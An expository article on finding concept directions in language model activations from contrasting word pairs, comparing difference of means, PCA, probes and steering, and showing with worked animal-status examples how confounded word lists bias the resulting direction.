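# Finding concepts in language models with contrasting word pairs, and what goes wrong when the words differ in more than the concept

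## Activations, directions and minimal pairs

A large language model is a program that predicts text, computing a very large quantity of intermediate numbers as it does so. Interpretability research tries to work out what those numbers stand for. In one common method, which is also one of the simplest, a researcher picks a concept, collects pairs of words or sentences that differ in it ("kind" and "cruel", or a true statement and a false one), runs both sides through the model, and averages the difference between the two sets of numbers. The result is a direction for the concept. Researchers use such directions to score other texts, compare them with directions for other concepts, or add them to the model's internal numbers to change what it writes. The method's weakness is that if the two sides also differ consistently in something besides the chosen concept, the average includes that difference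 too.

### What a model computes

A model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Computational Basis of Large Language Models' Decision Making in Social Simulation* (Ma, 2026) describes this process in Llama 3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. A common word such as "cat" is typically one token, while "sociologically" might split into "socio", "logical" and "ly". The model then looks up each token's list of 4,096 numbers in a table called the embedding matrix.

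These lists then pass through 32 layers. Each layer has an attention component, which brings in information from other tokens in the text, and a small feed-forward network, which processes the result. Each component computes an update, which the model adds to the list. The running total is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model turns the list into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. For example, after "The cat sat on the", it might give "mat" 70 percent and "floor" 20 percent.

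An activation is the list of numbers a model computes for one token at one layer. An activation with 4,096 numbers gives a point in a 4,096-dimensional space, just as two numbers give a point on a map. The word "cat" enters the model with the same numbers every time, but a few layers later its activation depends on the words before it. Anyone who reports a direction therefore has to state which layer and token it came from.

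### Scores and angles

A direction is a vector in this space that a researcher takes to represent a concept. The dot product of two vectors multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results. In two dimensions, for example, the dot product of the direction d = (3, 4) with the activation (2, 1) is 3 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 10. The length of a vector is the square root of its dot product with itself, so d is 5 units long. Dividing d by 5 gives a direction of length one, (0.6, 0.8), and the dot product of the activation with that is 2. This number is called the projection, and it measures how far the activation extends along the direction. Researchers usually use it to score how much of the concept a text contains. Cosine similarity is the projection divided by the length of the activation, and it ranges from 1 (same direction) through 0 (perpendicular) to −1 (opposite direction).

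| Activation | Projection onto d | Cosine similarity with d |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 2 | 0.89 |
| (4, 2) | 4 | 0.89 |
| (−2, 4) | 2 | 0.45 |
| (−4, 3) | 0 | 0 |

Doubling an activation doubles its projection onto a direction but doesn't change its cosine similarity with that direction. More importantly, different activations can have the same projection, as (2, 1) and (−2, 4) do on the direction (0.6, 0.8). A score on one direction doesn't measure anything perpendicular to it, so in a space of 4,096 dimensions, two texts with the same score can still differ in the other 4,095.

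Cosines also depend on the units. The vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1) have a cosine of 0.71. If the second coordinate is measured in units a third of the size, (1, 1) becomes (1, 3) and the cosine drops to 0.32. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out more generally, in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, that the idea that concepts are directions does not itself specify how to measure angles, so a researcher who reports a cosine has added that choice.

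A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a label from a model's activations. A linear probe does this by taking the dot product of the activations with a learned list of weights. Steering changes a model's output by adding a multiple of a direction to its activations while it runs. The best vector for reading a concept can differ from the vector the model uses to represent it. Suppose a model represents concept A along (1, 0) and concept B along (1, 0.1), which is almost the same direction. A probe that detects A and ignores B needs weights of (1, −10), which are nearly perpendicular to A's own direction. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that this can happen in general, though not if both vectors must have a length close to one.

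### The linear representation hypothesis

All of this assumes that neural networks represent concepts, or features of their input, as directions in activation space. Elhage and colleagues popularised this assumption in 2022 as the linear representation hypothesis. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) formalises it by defining an activation as a sum of vectors, one for each concept present. *Representations in Motion* (2026) lists directions that researchers have reported for sentiment, emotion, space and time, and the truth of factual statements.

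*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, in which all features are directions, from a weak one, in which some are. The strong version has counterexamples. For instance, some models appear to arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions. However, according to *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026), such circles can also emerge when a network compresses one-dimensional features. The weak version is almost impossible to refute, because researchers can blame any failure on having picked the wrong feature. Lee and colleagues therefore want researchers to tie each claim to a particular model, layer, feature and dataset, and to say whether they mean that the feature can be read from the activations or that the model uses it.

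A linear probe's accuracy can depend heavily on which feature it is trained to detect. In one experiment, researchers trained probes on a small model that had learned from records of the board game Othello. Probes trained to distinguish black stones from white ones were right only 62 to 75 percent of the time, while probes trained to distinguish the current player's stones from the opponent's were right 99 percent of the time. The model had a direction for which player owned a stone, and colour was the wrong way to describe that direction.

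Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) report recent evidence for the hypothesis in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*. They studied hierarchies (such as Cairo, Egypt, Northern Africa, Africa) in five domains and four models. For each level of a hierarchy, they fitted a linear map that approximates how the model gets from the child's activation ("Osaka") to the parent's ("Japan"). They then ran the map backwards from the parent to get a direction for "part of Japan". To classify a new item, they took the dot product of its activation with each candidate parent's direction and picked the parent with the highest result. In Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over levels, this found the right parent for 93 percent of organisations, 89 percent of people, 72 percent of organisms, 68 percent of locations and 52 percent of research topics.

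They tested whether the model uses these directions, as well as whether the directions can be read from its activations. They subtracted the direction for "part of France" from the activation of "Paris", added the one for "part of Germany", and checked whether the model now rated Germany more likely than France. In the same model, the success rate of these edits ranged from 35 percent for research topics to 67 percent for locations. Plain averages of the children's activations, which are more similar to the word-pair method, did worse on both tests. The averages identified the right parent in 29 to 47 percent of cases, and edits using them worked in 5 to 42 percent.

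That is decent evidence for the weak version, with some limits. Sakata and colleagues kept only items that the model already classified correctly in a multiple-choice test. Maps fitted in one domain still identified parent concepts fairly well in another, but edits made with them mostly failed there. The hierarchy as a whole occupied about 150 to 250 dimensions, so the study supports a direction for each parent concept, not a single direction for "higher up". The method also made odd errors, such as placing "dolphin" correctly among the cetaceans and then putting it under fish. In one model, Qwen3 14B, edits to organisms worked only 12 percent of the time. The prompt may have contributed to this low rate. With plain averages, the success rate for the same model and domain was 15 percent under a multiple-choice prompt and 54 percent under a prompt of the form "X is a".

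A direction can also change its meaning during a conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a probe on Google's Gemma 3 27B to separate true from false answers to yes/no questions. They then told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it a couple of reversed answers. On new questions, false answers now scored as more factual than true ones. They reasoned that the probe might have been tracking the answer the model was expected to give, which is normally the true one, rather than truth itself. They retrained the probe with opposite-day examples included and replayed a conversation about machine consciousness to the model. The probe still scored true answers to basic science questions as more factual, but on questions such as whether the model has subjective experiences, the scores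 of the two answers again switched order.

### From word vectors to activations

Arithmetic on word vectors is older than today's language models. From 2013 onwards, programs such as word2vec assigned every word a single fixed vector, learned from the words that tend to surround it. Adding and subtracting these vectors could solve analogies, such as king − man + woman, which lands close to queen. *The Geometry of Culture* (Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans, 2018) cites success rates as high as 74 percent on a test of about 20,000 analogies. But high accuracy did not carry over to every test. Lee and colleagues note that GloVe, another set of word vectors, scored 75 percent on one analogy test and below 30 percent on a larger one.

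If woman − man is a step along a gender axis, then she − he and her − him should be roughly the same step. Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans averaged several such differences to get a gender axis, did the same with pairs like rich and poor to get a class axis, and projected other words onto these axes. Softball and tennis fell on the feminine side, boxing and hockey on the masculine side, and soccer close to neutral. To check such projections, they surveyed 398 people about 59 everyday items.

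In *Semantic projection*, Grand, Blank and colleagues (2018) applied the idea to categories including animals, which they ordered by size, intelligence or danger. Their size axis was the average of the nine differences between each of "large", "big", "huge" and each of "small", "little", "tiny". The differences for a feature were only partly alike. Across the features they studied, the cosine between one difference and the average of the other eight was 0.533, compared with 0.095 against the average for a different feature. The words in each pair also differ in ways unrelated to the concept, and averaging reduces the effect of those that vary from pair to pair but not of those that all the pairs share.

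Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, applied the method to the embedding matrices of modern language models. They built 28 axes from ten pairs of opposites each and projected 301 words onto these axes. The projections correlated with human ratings, with correlations between 0.3 and 0.7. Many pairs of axes had cosines between 0.1 and 0.3, and pushing a word along one axis shifted the model's judgements on others in proportion to the cosine. For example, moving "winter" towards "beautiful" also made the model more likely to describe it as kind. The overlaps largely matched those in the human ratings, where pleasant qualities also go together. An overlap between two directions may therefore come from a real association in the language rather than a mistake in building them.

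Later work moved from fixed word vectors to activations, which depend on context. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) subtracted a model's activation for "Calm" from its activation for "Anger" and added the difference at layer 20 to make the model's writing angrier. Using the word embeddings alone, without the earlier layers' processing, had a much weaker effect, so most of the vector's effect comes from what the model computes about the words. The usual method today, the difference of means, is the same subtraction done with averages over many examples.

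### Minimal pairs

Subtracting one side of a pair from the other makes sense if the two sides are alike in everything except the concept. Linguists call two such expressions a minimal pair. "Pat" and "bat" differ in one sound, and since they are different words, English must treat p and b as distinct. "The dog slept" and "The dogs slept" differ only in number. In the present tense, the verb would change too ("the dog sleeps", "the dogs sleep"). If a model's activations for "slept" differ between the two past-tense sentences, the difference must come from the noun's number or the token that marks it, because the animal, verb, tense and word order are the same.

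This is harder with longer texts. The LessWrong post *Assert, Don't Describe* describes pairs of passages about animal welfare, matched in length at around 140 characters. Each pair varies one feature of style and is meant to hold the others constant. One feature is hedged versus assertive wording, and another is high versus low certainty. A writer probably can't change one of these without changing the other at least slightly.

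The difficulty is worse with nouns. English has a regular way to turn "dog" into "dogs", but no way to turn it into a word for the same animal with lower social standing. "Cur" comes close, but it is also old-fashioned and insulting. A researcher who wants a direction for status has to pair "dog" with another animal, and the two will differ in many other ways. It is then unclear what the direction represents, or what it means if that direction lines up with the one for another concept.

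A researcher might build a direction from words for high-status and low-status animals and compare it with a direction for compassion. Status here means how highly people regard an animal. *Speciesism in everyday language* (Leach, 2022) reviews research which found that people show less concern for pigs, cows and chickens than for dogs and cats.

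## How pairs of words are turned into a direction

### Four pairs, step by step

A researcher who wants a direction for animal status starts with two lists of words. The first might be dog, horse, eagle and lion, which people regard highly, and the second pig, donkey, pigeon and rat, which they don't. The researcher puts each word into the same sentence, such as "Tell me about the dog." Using "a" instead of "the" would require "an" before "eagle", so the sentences would differ in a second word. The researcher then runs all eight sentences through the model and records one activation from each, at the same layer and position in the sentence. To get the direction, the researcher subtracts each low-status animal's activation from that of its high-status partner, averages the differences, and divides the average by its length.

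The table works through this with invented activations of two numbers each.

| Pair | High-status word | Low-status word | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog, pig | (8, 3) | (4, 2) | (4, 1) |
| horse, donkey | (6, 5) | (2, 3) | (4, 2) |
| eagle, pigeon | (6, 9) | (2, 5) | (4, 4) |
| lion, rat | (8, 11) | (4, 6) | (4, 5) |
| Average | (7, 7) | (3, 4) | (4, 3) |

For N pairs, with hᵢ⁺ the activation of the high-status word in pair i and hᵢ⁻ that of its partner, the difference of means is

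v = (1/N) Σᵢ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻) = μ⁺ − μ⁻

where μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the average activations of the two lists. Here v is (4, 3), which has a length of 5, so the direction of length one is (0.8, 0.6).

The choice of pairs doesn't affect the result, because the average of the differences equals the difference of the averages. Matching dog with donkey and horse with pig still gives (4, 3). Pairs mainly help with writing the lists, since someone looking for a partner for "eagle" will probably pick another bird. They also let the researcher check the difference within each pair. *Who Moved My Z Boson?* (2026), which applies the method to a neural network for particle physics, points out that these differences can be large and still cancel in the average. Differences that the pairs share don't cancel, and three of the four high-status animals here are also bigger than their partners.

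*Selective Steering* (2026) describes the difference of means as the most established way to build a steering vector, and as the direction that separates the two groups the most. This direction does put the two groups' averages furthest apart, but other methods are better at sorting individual words into the right list.

### Which token and which layer

The activation at "dog" depends only on the text up to that word, but activations at later tokens can contain information about the dog too. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) used the template "Tell me about {word}." and recorded the activation at the last token before the model's reply. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (Wybitul, Rando and colleagues, 2026) adapted this method but recorded the activation at the word itself. It studied early layers, where the model has not yet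 moved much information about a word to the tokens after it.

Words that the model splits into several tokens, which probably include some animal names, are harder to turn into directions. In *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) took 500 words that are normally one token and split each into fragments, such as "air" and "port" for "airport". They then tried to recover each original word by finding the closest of 500 known directions. Using the vector for the first fragment, or the average of the vectors for both, they found the right word at most 66.8 percent of the time across five models. They found it 98.0 to 99.8 percent of the time when they instead placed the fragments in a fixed passage that continues with "The capital of France is Paris", read the activations over that later sentence, and subtracted the usual activation at each position. For a list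 that mixes short and long animal names, reading the activations at a later token seems safer.

There is no standard layer. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, used layer 13 of a Llama chat model with 7 billion parameters, while *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) used layer 20 of the 28 in Qwen 2.5-7B. Researchers usually try several layers and keep one where the direction works well for their purpose. This is reasonable for steering but riskier for claims about what a model represents, because trying thirty layers and reporting one gives a researcher thirty chances to find an interesting result.

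### Principal components

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a set of points varies the most (the first principal component). *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) describes a common way to apply it to pairs, which is to subtract the average difference from each pair's difference (centring) and take the first principal component of the results. PCA doesn't distinguish a direction from its opposite, so the researcher has to choose the sign afterwards, for instance by checking which sign gives higher scores to labelled examples of the concept.

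Centring is routine in PCA. Without it, the first component can point towards the average of the data, as Gallagher, O'Sullivan and Palacios (2020) explain in *The Effect of Data Centering on PCA Models*. But here the researcher wants the average of the differences. In the animal example, subtracting (4, 3) from the four differences leaves (0, −2), (0, −1), (0, 1) and (0, 2). Centring has removed the difference of 4 in the first coordinate that every pair shared, so the first component is (0, 1), which points along the coordinate that varies from pair to pair.

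The result now depends on the pairing as well. If the researcher matches dog with donkey and horse with pig, the difference of means stays the same, but the first component moves to (−0.53, 0.85), almost perpendicular to it. Im and Li describe the extreme case, in which every pair differs by the same vector. The average is then exactly that vector, but there is no first component because the differences have no variance.

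In *Two bugs in repeng*, the programmer bamdad reports that subtracting the average difference removed the concept from a steering vector built with repeng, a software library for making such vectors. The aim was a vector for a single concept, so the positive prompt was always "Tell me about oceans." and only the other prompt changed, over a list of ordinary words. Write p for the activation of the ocean prompt and nᵢ for that of ordinary word i. The differences are p − nᵢ, and their average is p − n̄, where n̄ is the average of the ordinary words' activations. Subtracting this average from each difference leaves n̄ − nᵢ, which does not contain p, so any other concept would have given the same direction.

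The measurements matched the algebra. At every layer, the direction had a cosine of 1.000, ignoring sign, with the first component of the ordinary words alone. Directions from two halves of the data agreed at only about 0.1 to 0.4, compared with 0.98 for the difference of means. The bug report covers only contrasts with a fixed positive prompt, so it isn't evidence against the library's normal use. bamdad also found that the library's PCA used a random procedure without a fixed seed. For weak or abstract concepts, rerunning it on identical inputs gave vectors with cosines of 0.52 to 0.90 with each other.

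*EasySteer* (2025), another steering framework, offers a version of PCA that avoids the centring problem by subtracting each pair's midpoint from its two activations. Each pair then contributes half of its difference and the negative of that half. These add up to zero, so further centring removes nothing. For the four animal pairs this gives (0.77, 0.64), which is nearly the difference of means. The framework also offers PCA applied directly to the differences, so "PCA on contrastive pairs" could mean either of two quite different vectors.

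### Probes

The researcher trains a logistic probe to predict which list a word came from and uses its weights as the direction. The probe is trained only to sort the words, so it can give little weight to a coordinate where the lists' averages differ a lot if the words within each list also vary a lot there. In the example, the averages differ by 4 in the first coordinate and by 3 in the second. But the second coordinate ranges from 2 to 6 among the low-status animals and from 3 to 11 among the high-status ones, so it is a poor predictor of which list a word belongs to.

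Fisher's linear discriminant is an older classifier that serves much the same purpose and has an exact formula. It multiplies the difference of means by the inverse of the covariance matrix, where the covariance matrix is a table of how much each coordinate varies and how much the coordinates vary together. For the animals, the result is (0.99, 0.12), which gives little weight to the second coordinate.

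*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) calls the difference of means a "pattern" and the probe a "filter", following a distinction from brain imaging. The pattern is the direction in which activations move when the concept changes, if nothing else changes with it. The filter is the direction along which the concept is easiest to detect. The two directions are the same if the activations vary equally in every direction.

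They also show what each method maximises. For a direction of length one, let G be the gap between the average projections of the two lists, V the variance of all the projections, and R² the squared correlation between the projections and the list labels. When the lists are the same size, R² = G²/(4V). Fisher's discriminant maximises R². The difference of means maximises R² × V, which equals G²/4 and so depends only on the gap. As the power of V in this product increases, the best direction turns towards the first principal component of the activations themselves.

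| Method | Direction | G | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | (0.80, 0.60) | 5.0 | 0.68 |
| Fisher's discriminant | (0.99, 0.12) | 4.3 | 0.81 |
| PCA of all eight activations | (0.50, 0.87) | 4.6 | 0.52 |
| PCA of pairs, each centred on its midpoint | (0.77, 0.64) | 5.0 | 0.66 |
| PCA of differences, centred on their average | (0, 1) | 3.0 | 0.26 |

The best direction depends on its purpose. Fel and colleagues trained image classifiers to tell landbirds from waterbirds without relying on the background, by penalising them for using a background direction. With Fisher's direction, accuracy on the hardest group of images was only about 61 to 63 percent. Accuracy rose quickly as they gave variance more weight, levelled off around the difference of means and slightly beyond it, and fell again towards the principal component. The penalty has to act on the direction along which the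 background changes the activations, which can differ from the direction that best detects the background.

For steering, Im and Li prove that adding the average difference to every negative activation brings the activations closer to their positive partners, in mean squared distance, than adding any other single vector. This follows from a general property of averages and would hold even if the two lists differed in word length, so it gives no reason to think that the vector represents the target concept. They also found that steering with the average difference gave higher accuracy than steering with a vector from PCA or a classifier on all seven behaviours they tested.

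The difference of means is also more stable than probe weights. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained each probe five times on overlapping parts of the data and compared the two least similar versions. The median cosine between their weights was 0.82 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.84 in Qwen 2.5 7B, compared with 0.99 for the difference of means. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) used a harder test, dividing its topics into halves. For one model reading English, the two halves agreed at 0.858 with the difference of means and 0.516 with probe weights. But in Yoruba the same model's figures were 0.105 and −0.016, so neither method gave a usable direction. The comparison may also favour the difference of means somewhat, because it did not look for the layers where the probes were most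 stable.

A direction can be stable and still represent the wrong thing. *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) modified prompts in six ways to build directions for six aspects of how a model represents its own situation. The differences of means all pointed in much the same direction. The paper attributes this to a shared signal that the prompt had been modified. The weights of probes trained on the same contrasts were almost perpendicular, with no cosine above 0.15 in one large Qwen model, so the probes had found something specific to each contrast that the differences of means obscured. Even so, perpendicular weights are weak evidence that a model represents the six aspects separately, because a probe's weights can be nearly perpendicular to the direction of the concept it detects.

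The choice of method often makes less difference. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) compared the two methods on 36 datasets, each with 500 positive and 500 negative examples. Datasets whose positive and negative examples separated well along the difference of means also tended to separate well along the weights of a logistic probe. Finding both directions takes very little compute, and a low cosine between them is a reason to recheck the word lists.

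### Opposites, and presence against absence

Researchers can compare high-status animals with their opposite, low-status animals, or with neutral words. Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry Of Conceptors In Neural-Activation Spaces*, call these bipolar and unipolar contrasts. In their film review example, the bipolar contrast pairs "This film is wonderful" with "This film is awful", and the unipolar contrast pairs it with "This film lasts two hours", which expresses no judgement. The bipolar vector is μ⁺ − μ⁻ and the unipolar vector is μ⁺ − μ⁰, where μ⁺, μ⁻ and μ⁰ are the average activations of the positive, negative and neutral examples.

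Suppose neutral words such as "table" and "window" have an average activation of (1, 5). Subtracting this baseline gives (6, 2) for the high-status animals and (2, −1) for the low-status animals. Both vectors include whatever distinguishes animals from the neutral words, so neither is a direction for status. Subtracting the second vector from the first gives (4, 3) again, because the baseline cancels.

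Wybitul and colleagues used a baseline of this kind to get a vector for a single word. They took the word's activation and subtracted the average activation of 100 words, ranging from "gondola" to "knowledge". Activations aren't centred on zero, so without this subtraction, a large component shared by all words would dominate every cosine similarity.

To find out how much these vectors had in common with pictures, Wybitul and colleagues started from a plain grey image and adjusted it until its representation in Gemma 3 4B, a model that takes both text and images, matched the vector for a word. They then showed the image to GPT-5 and asked which animal (or season, or sport) it was. With vectors from layer 1, GPT-5 recognised more than half of the animals. So the vector for "lion" can carry information about what a lion looks like, and subtracting the vector for "rat" from it compares the animals'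 looks as well as their status.

A direction made from a pair of opposites also has an obvious meaning when it is negated, because high-minus-low becomes low-minus-high. The negative of "lion minus the average word" has no such meaning. Lindsey makes this point about vectors made by subtracting the mean over other randomly chosen words. In experiments on whether Claude models can detect a vector added to their activations, Lindsey also added the negatives of such vectors, and the words the models reported, such as "mirror" and "Pennsylvania", followed no pattern.

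Sometimes a researcher has no list of opposites or neutral examples. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) describes a common substitute, which is to take the average of the examples that show the concept, μ⁺, and subtract the average of the whole dataset, including those same examples. Including them doesn't change the direction. If a share s of the examples show the concept and the rest have average μʳ, the overall average is sμ⁺ + (1 − s)μʳ. Subtracting this from μ⁺ leaves (1 − s)(μ⁺ − μʳ), which is shorter than the ordinary difference of means but points the same way. The direction still depends on which examples make up the rest.

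Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues compared contrasts between opposites with contrasts between presence and absence. They used conceptors, which are filters that keep several directions at different strengths, whereas a difference of means keeps only one. The goal was to make positive examples more positive and negative examples more negative at the same time. Conceptors with 20 directions did this in all 30 test conditions when built from opposites, but in only 7 when built from presence and absence. Adding a difference of means never did both, as expected, because it moves every activation the same way. The scores come from a classifier applied to the edited activations, so they don't measure the effect on what the models write. They do suggest that researchers interested in both ends of a scale should include both in the contrast.

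### From single prompts to whole responses

The "Anger" minus "Calm" vector in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* came from Activation Addition, a 2023 method that uses a single pair of prompts, with no averaging. It pads the shorter prompt so that both have the same number of tokens, subtracts one prompt's activations from the other's at each position, and adds a multiple of the result to the activations at the first tokens of the user's prompt.

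The researchers found their pairs by trial and error, also trying layers between 6 and 24 and multipliers between 3 and 20. They showed 11 of the 12 vectors they thought had worked. With a single pair, any difference between the two prompts ends up in the vector, and it can be hard to guess what the difference will be. One of their pairs was "I talk about weddings constantly" and "I do not talk about weddings constantly". Adding the resulting vector made GPT-2-XL, a small model from 2019, bring up weddings, even though both sentences mention weddings and the difference might well have been mostly about negation.

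Later work replaced the pair of prompts with many pairs of complete responses. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes an automated procedure that needs only the name of a character trait, such as "evil", and a description of it. The procedure generates prompts that bring out the trait or its opposite, collects the model's responses, and takes the difference in average activation between responses that show the trait and those that don't. The main experiments covered evil, sycophancy (insincere flattery) and a tendency to make up facts, in two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

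*Persona Vectors in Games* describes how this was done for a direction from selfish to altruistic. Another model, GPT-4.1-mini, rated each response from 0 to 100 for altruism, and the researchers kept a pair only if the altruistic response scored at least 50 and its partner scored less. They then averaged the activations over all the tokens of each response before subtracting. By mid-2026 the procedure was routine enough for *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) to apply it to 53 traits.

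Using pairs of responses instead of single words lets the researcher contrast the behaviour they want to study, and a judge can check that the behaviour is present. But the researcher no longer controls the wording, because the model writes both responses. An altruistic answer may also be longer, warmer or more hesitant than a selfish one.

A direction for compassion usually comes from responses or personas, while a direction for animal status comes from single words. The first is computed from activations averaged over hundreds of tokens of the model's own writing, and the second from activations at one token of a short prompt. Even when both directions come from the same layer, this difference in method could account for part of any difference between them.

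### Word lists built automatically

In *AutoLexSteer*, Wang, Cowley and colleagues (2026) return to contrasts between words and try to control them better. They point out that the two sides of a contrast often differ in length, grammar, shared vocabulary or format as well as in the concept. To address this, they give the model a list of clues to a word, as in a word-guessing game, but never the word itself.

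For example, to get a vector from "treasury" to "bank", the researchers use two prompts in which the model has to guess a word from clues. The clues for "bank" are money, finance, teller and account, and the clues for "treasury" are money, finance, bonds and reserve. The shared clues should cancel, leaving the difference between the distinctive ones. The researchers chose 15 common nouns as targets, found related words in WordNet (a database of English word meanings), and had GPT-4o write 500 pairs of clue lists for each pair of words. They then kept only the lists that passed four filters.

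- A clue could not be either of the two words, a form of one, a near-synonym, or something as vague as "thing", and the two lists could not differ in length by more than two tokens.
- GPT-4o checked, among other things, that the shared clues fitted both words and that the distinctive clues fitted the right one.
- A logistic probe on the model's activations had to be able to tell the two sides apart reasonably well. (The threshold was a 70 percent chance of scoring a random positive list above a random negative one.)
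- Pairs whose positive lists were nearly identical were merged.

About 130 of the 500 pairs remained. The vector was the difference between the mean activations for the two sides of these pairs, taken at the last token of each prompt, at layer 11 in Llama 3.1 8B and layer 8 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

To test the vectors, Wang and colleagues added them while the model completed sentences, and had GPT-4o score the completions from 0 (no shift towards the target word) to 2 (a clear shift). In Llama, sentences that already led towards the target scored 1.28, sentences that led towards the other word scored 0.66, and unrelated sentences scored 0.18. A vector made by subtracting the two words' input embeddings scored 0.43, 0.21 and 0.24 on the same three groups, and made the text much less fluent. The 0.66 is the most informative score, because those sentences would otherwise have ended in the other word,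 "treasury", and the vector partly shifted them towards the target.

They also built vectors to the same target from different starting words, such as "lender" or "brokerage" in place of "treasury". For the three targets whose cosines they report, the cosine similarity between these vectors was only about 0.3 to 0.4. A vector towards "bank" therefore depends heavily on what "bank" is compared with, even when a careful procedure produced both lists. Averaging the vectors from five starting words improved the score from 0.66 to 0.79, and the averaged vector had some effect (0.59) on related words that weren't used to build it. The same approach worked for refusing harmful requests and for honesty, though the researchers had to choose those starting words by hand.

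These filters are stricter than those most researchers apply to their word lists. They rule out differences in length and clues that give the answer away, but they don't check whether the distinctive clues share some other property. The remaining clues for "bank" include teller, deposit and mortgage, and those for "treasury" include bonds, fiscal and government, so the vector could partly represent the difference between private customers and the state. The probe can't reveal this, because it can use any difference between the lists to tell them apart.

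Animal words would have the same problem. Clues for "dog" and "pig" could share "mammal" and "tail", but the dog clues could also include "leash" and "loyal", and the pig clues "sty" and "bacon". Such a pair could well pass all four filters, and the difference between its two sides would reflect pets and food at least as much as status.

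## What else differs between the two word lists

Researchers who subtract the activations for low-status animals from those for high-status animals usually call the result a status direction. They are inferring what the vector represents from how the words were chosen, and this inference needs three premises.

1. The two sides of each pair differ in the target concept.
2. Their other differences cancel when the researcher averages the pairs.
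3. The model encodes the concept the same way for every word and context that the claim covers.

Researchers rarely state what they assume about the other differences between the two word lists. Sood (2025) does so in *One Concept at a Time*, a paper on measuring how a single feature of a text, such as a respectful tone, affects its readers. The method assumes that the main consistent change across many pairs is the concept, and that incidental changes average out.

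The first premise is easy to satisfy with a good template. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) uses pairs such as "a teacher is happy" and "a teacher is sad", with 100 different subjects. These pairs clearly differ in happiness. Such pairs are also easy to write for grammar, and *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) describes a benchmark with 67,000 of them. Single nouns are harder to pair, and they may have a second meaning (a "rat" can be an informer).

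In many datasets of multiple-choice questions, both sides of a pair contain the same question and options, and only the final letter, A or B, differs. The letters themselves have nothing to do with the concept, so the pair is useful for finding it only if the model links each letter to the option it stands for.

### What averaging removes

The second premise is easier to examine with a formula. Write the difference between the two activations in pair i as

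dᵢ = aᵢt + Σⱼ bᵢⱼzⱼ + eᵢ

Here t is the direction of length one in which the activation moves when only the target concept changes, and aᵢ is how much pair i differs in that concept. Each zⱼ is the same kind of direction for some other property j, such as size, and bᵢⱼ is how much the pair differs in that property. The last term, eᵢ, is noise that varies from pair to pair and averages zero. The formula assumes that the effects of different properties add up, as the linear representation hypothesis suggests. Averaging n pairs gives

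v = āt + Σⱼ b̄ⱼzⱼ + ē

where the bars stand for averages. If the noise in each pair is independent and has a typical length of σ, the noise in the average has a typical length of about σ/√n, so four times as many pairs halve it. The averages b̄ⱼ don't shrink like this. If a researcher's high-status animals tend to be bigger than their partners, a longer list chosen the same way will have the same tendency.

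The table shows the consequence with invented numbers. On average, the two words in a pair differ by 4 in the target concept and by 3 in one other property, whose direction is perpendicular to t. The noise in each pair has length 20.

| Pairs | Length of remaining noise | Cosine with target concept | Cosine between two independent estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.3 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
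| 1,000 | 0.6 | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| 10,000 | 0.2 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Adding more pairs with the same bias makes the estimated direction more precise but does not remove the bias. With 10,000 pairs each, two researchers working separately would get nearly the same direction, 37 degrees away from the target concept.

Real directions also change little after relatively few pairs. For most of the 36 datasets in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a vector from 100 random pairs had a cosine above 0.9 with the vector from all 500. When the prompts included instructions to show or avoid the behaviour, ten pairs were often enough for a cosine of 0.95. The instructions probably helped partly by giving the pairs more wording in common. Vectors from prompts with these instructions steered the model no better than the others.

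The n in the formula counts independent examples, which can be far fewer than the number of sentences. The 100 pairs about happy and sad people have 100 different subjects, such as teachers and chefs, so the effects of individual subjects average out. But every pair ends in the same two words, so anything else that distinguishes "happy" from "sad", such as how often people use each word, is in all 100 differences. For those properties, n is one. Similarly, putting four pairs of animals into 50 sentences gives 200 pairs of prompts but only four pairs of animals.

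Short lists can also be lopsided by accident. If each of four pairs is equally likely to lean either way on a property unrelated to status, the chance that all four lean the same way is one in eight. With 20 independent properties of this kind, there is a 93 percent chance that all four pairs lean the same way on at least one. A longer list would fix this, but anyone who reuses the same four pairs will have the same imbalance.

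Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, tested the difference between noise and bias by deliberately damaging datasets. They used three open models and six behaviours, such as power-seeking, and built each vector from 800 pairs. Replacing up to 40 percent of the data with random strings of characters shortened the vector but barely changed its direction. Swapping the positive and negative labels had a similar effect. This agrees with the algebra, since swapping a share p of the pairs multiplies the expected average by 1 − 2p, which doesn't change its direction as long as p is below a half.

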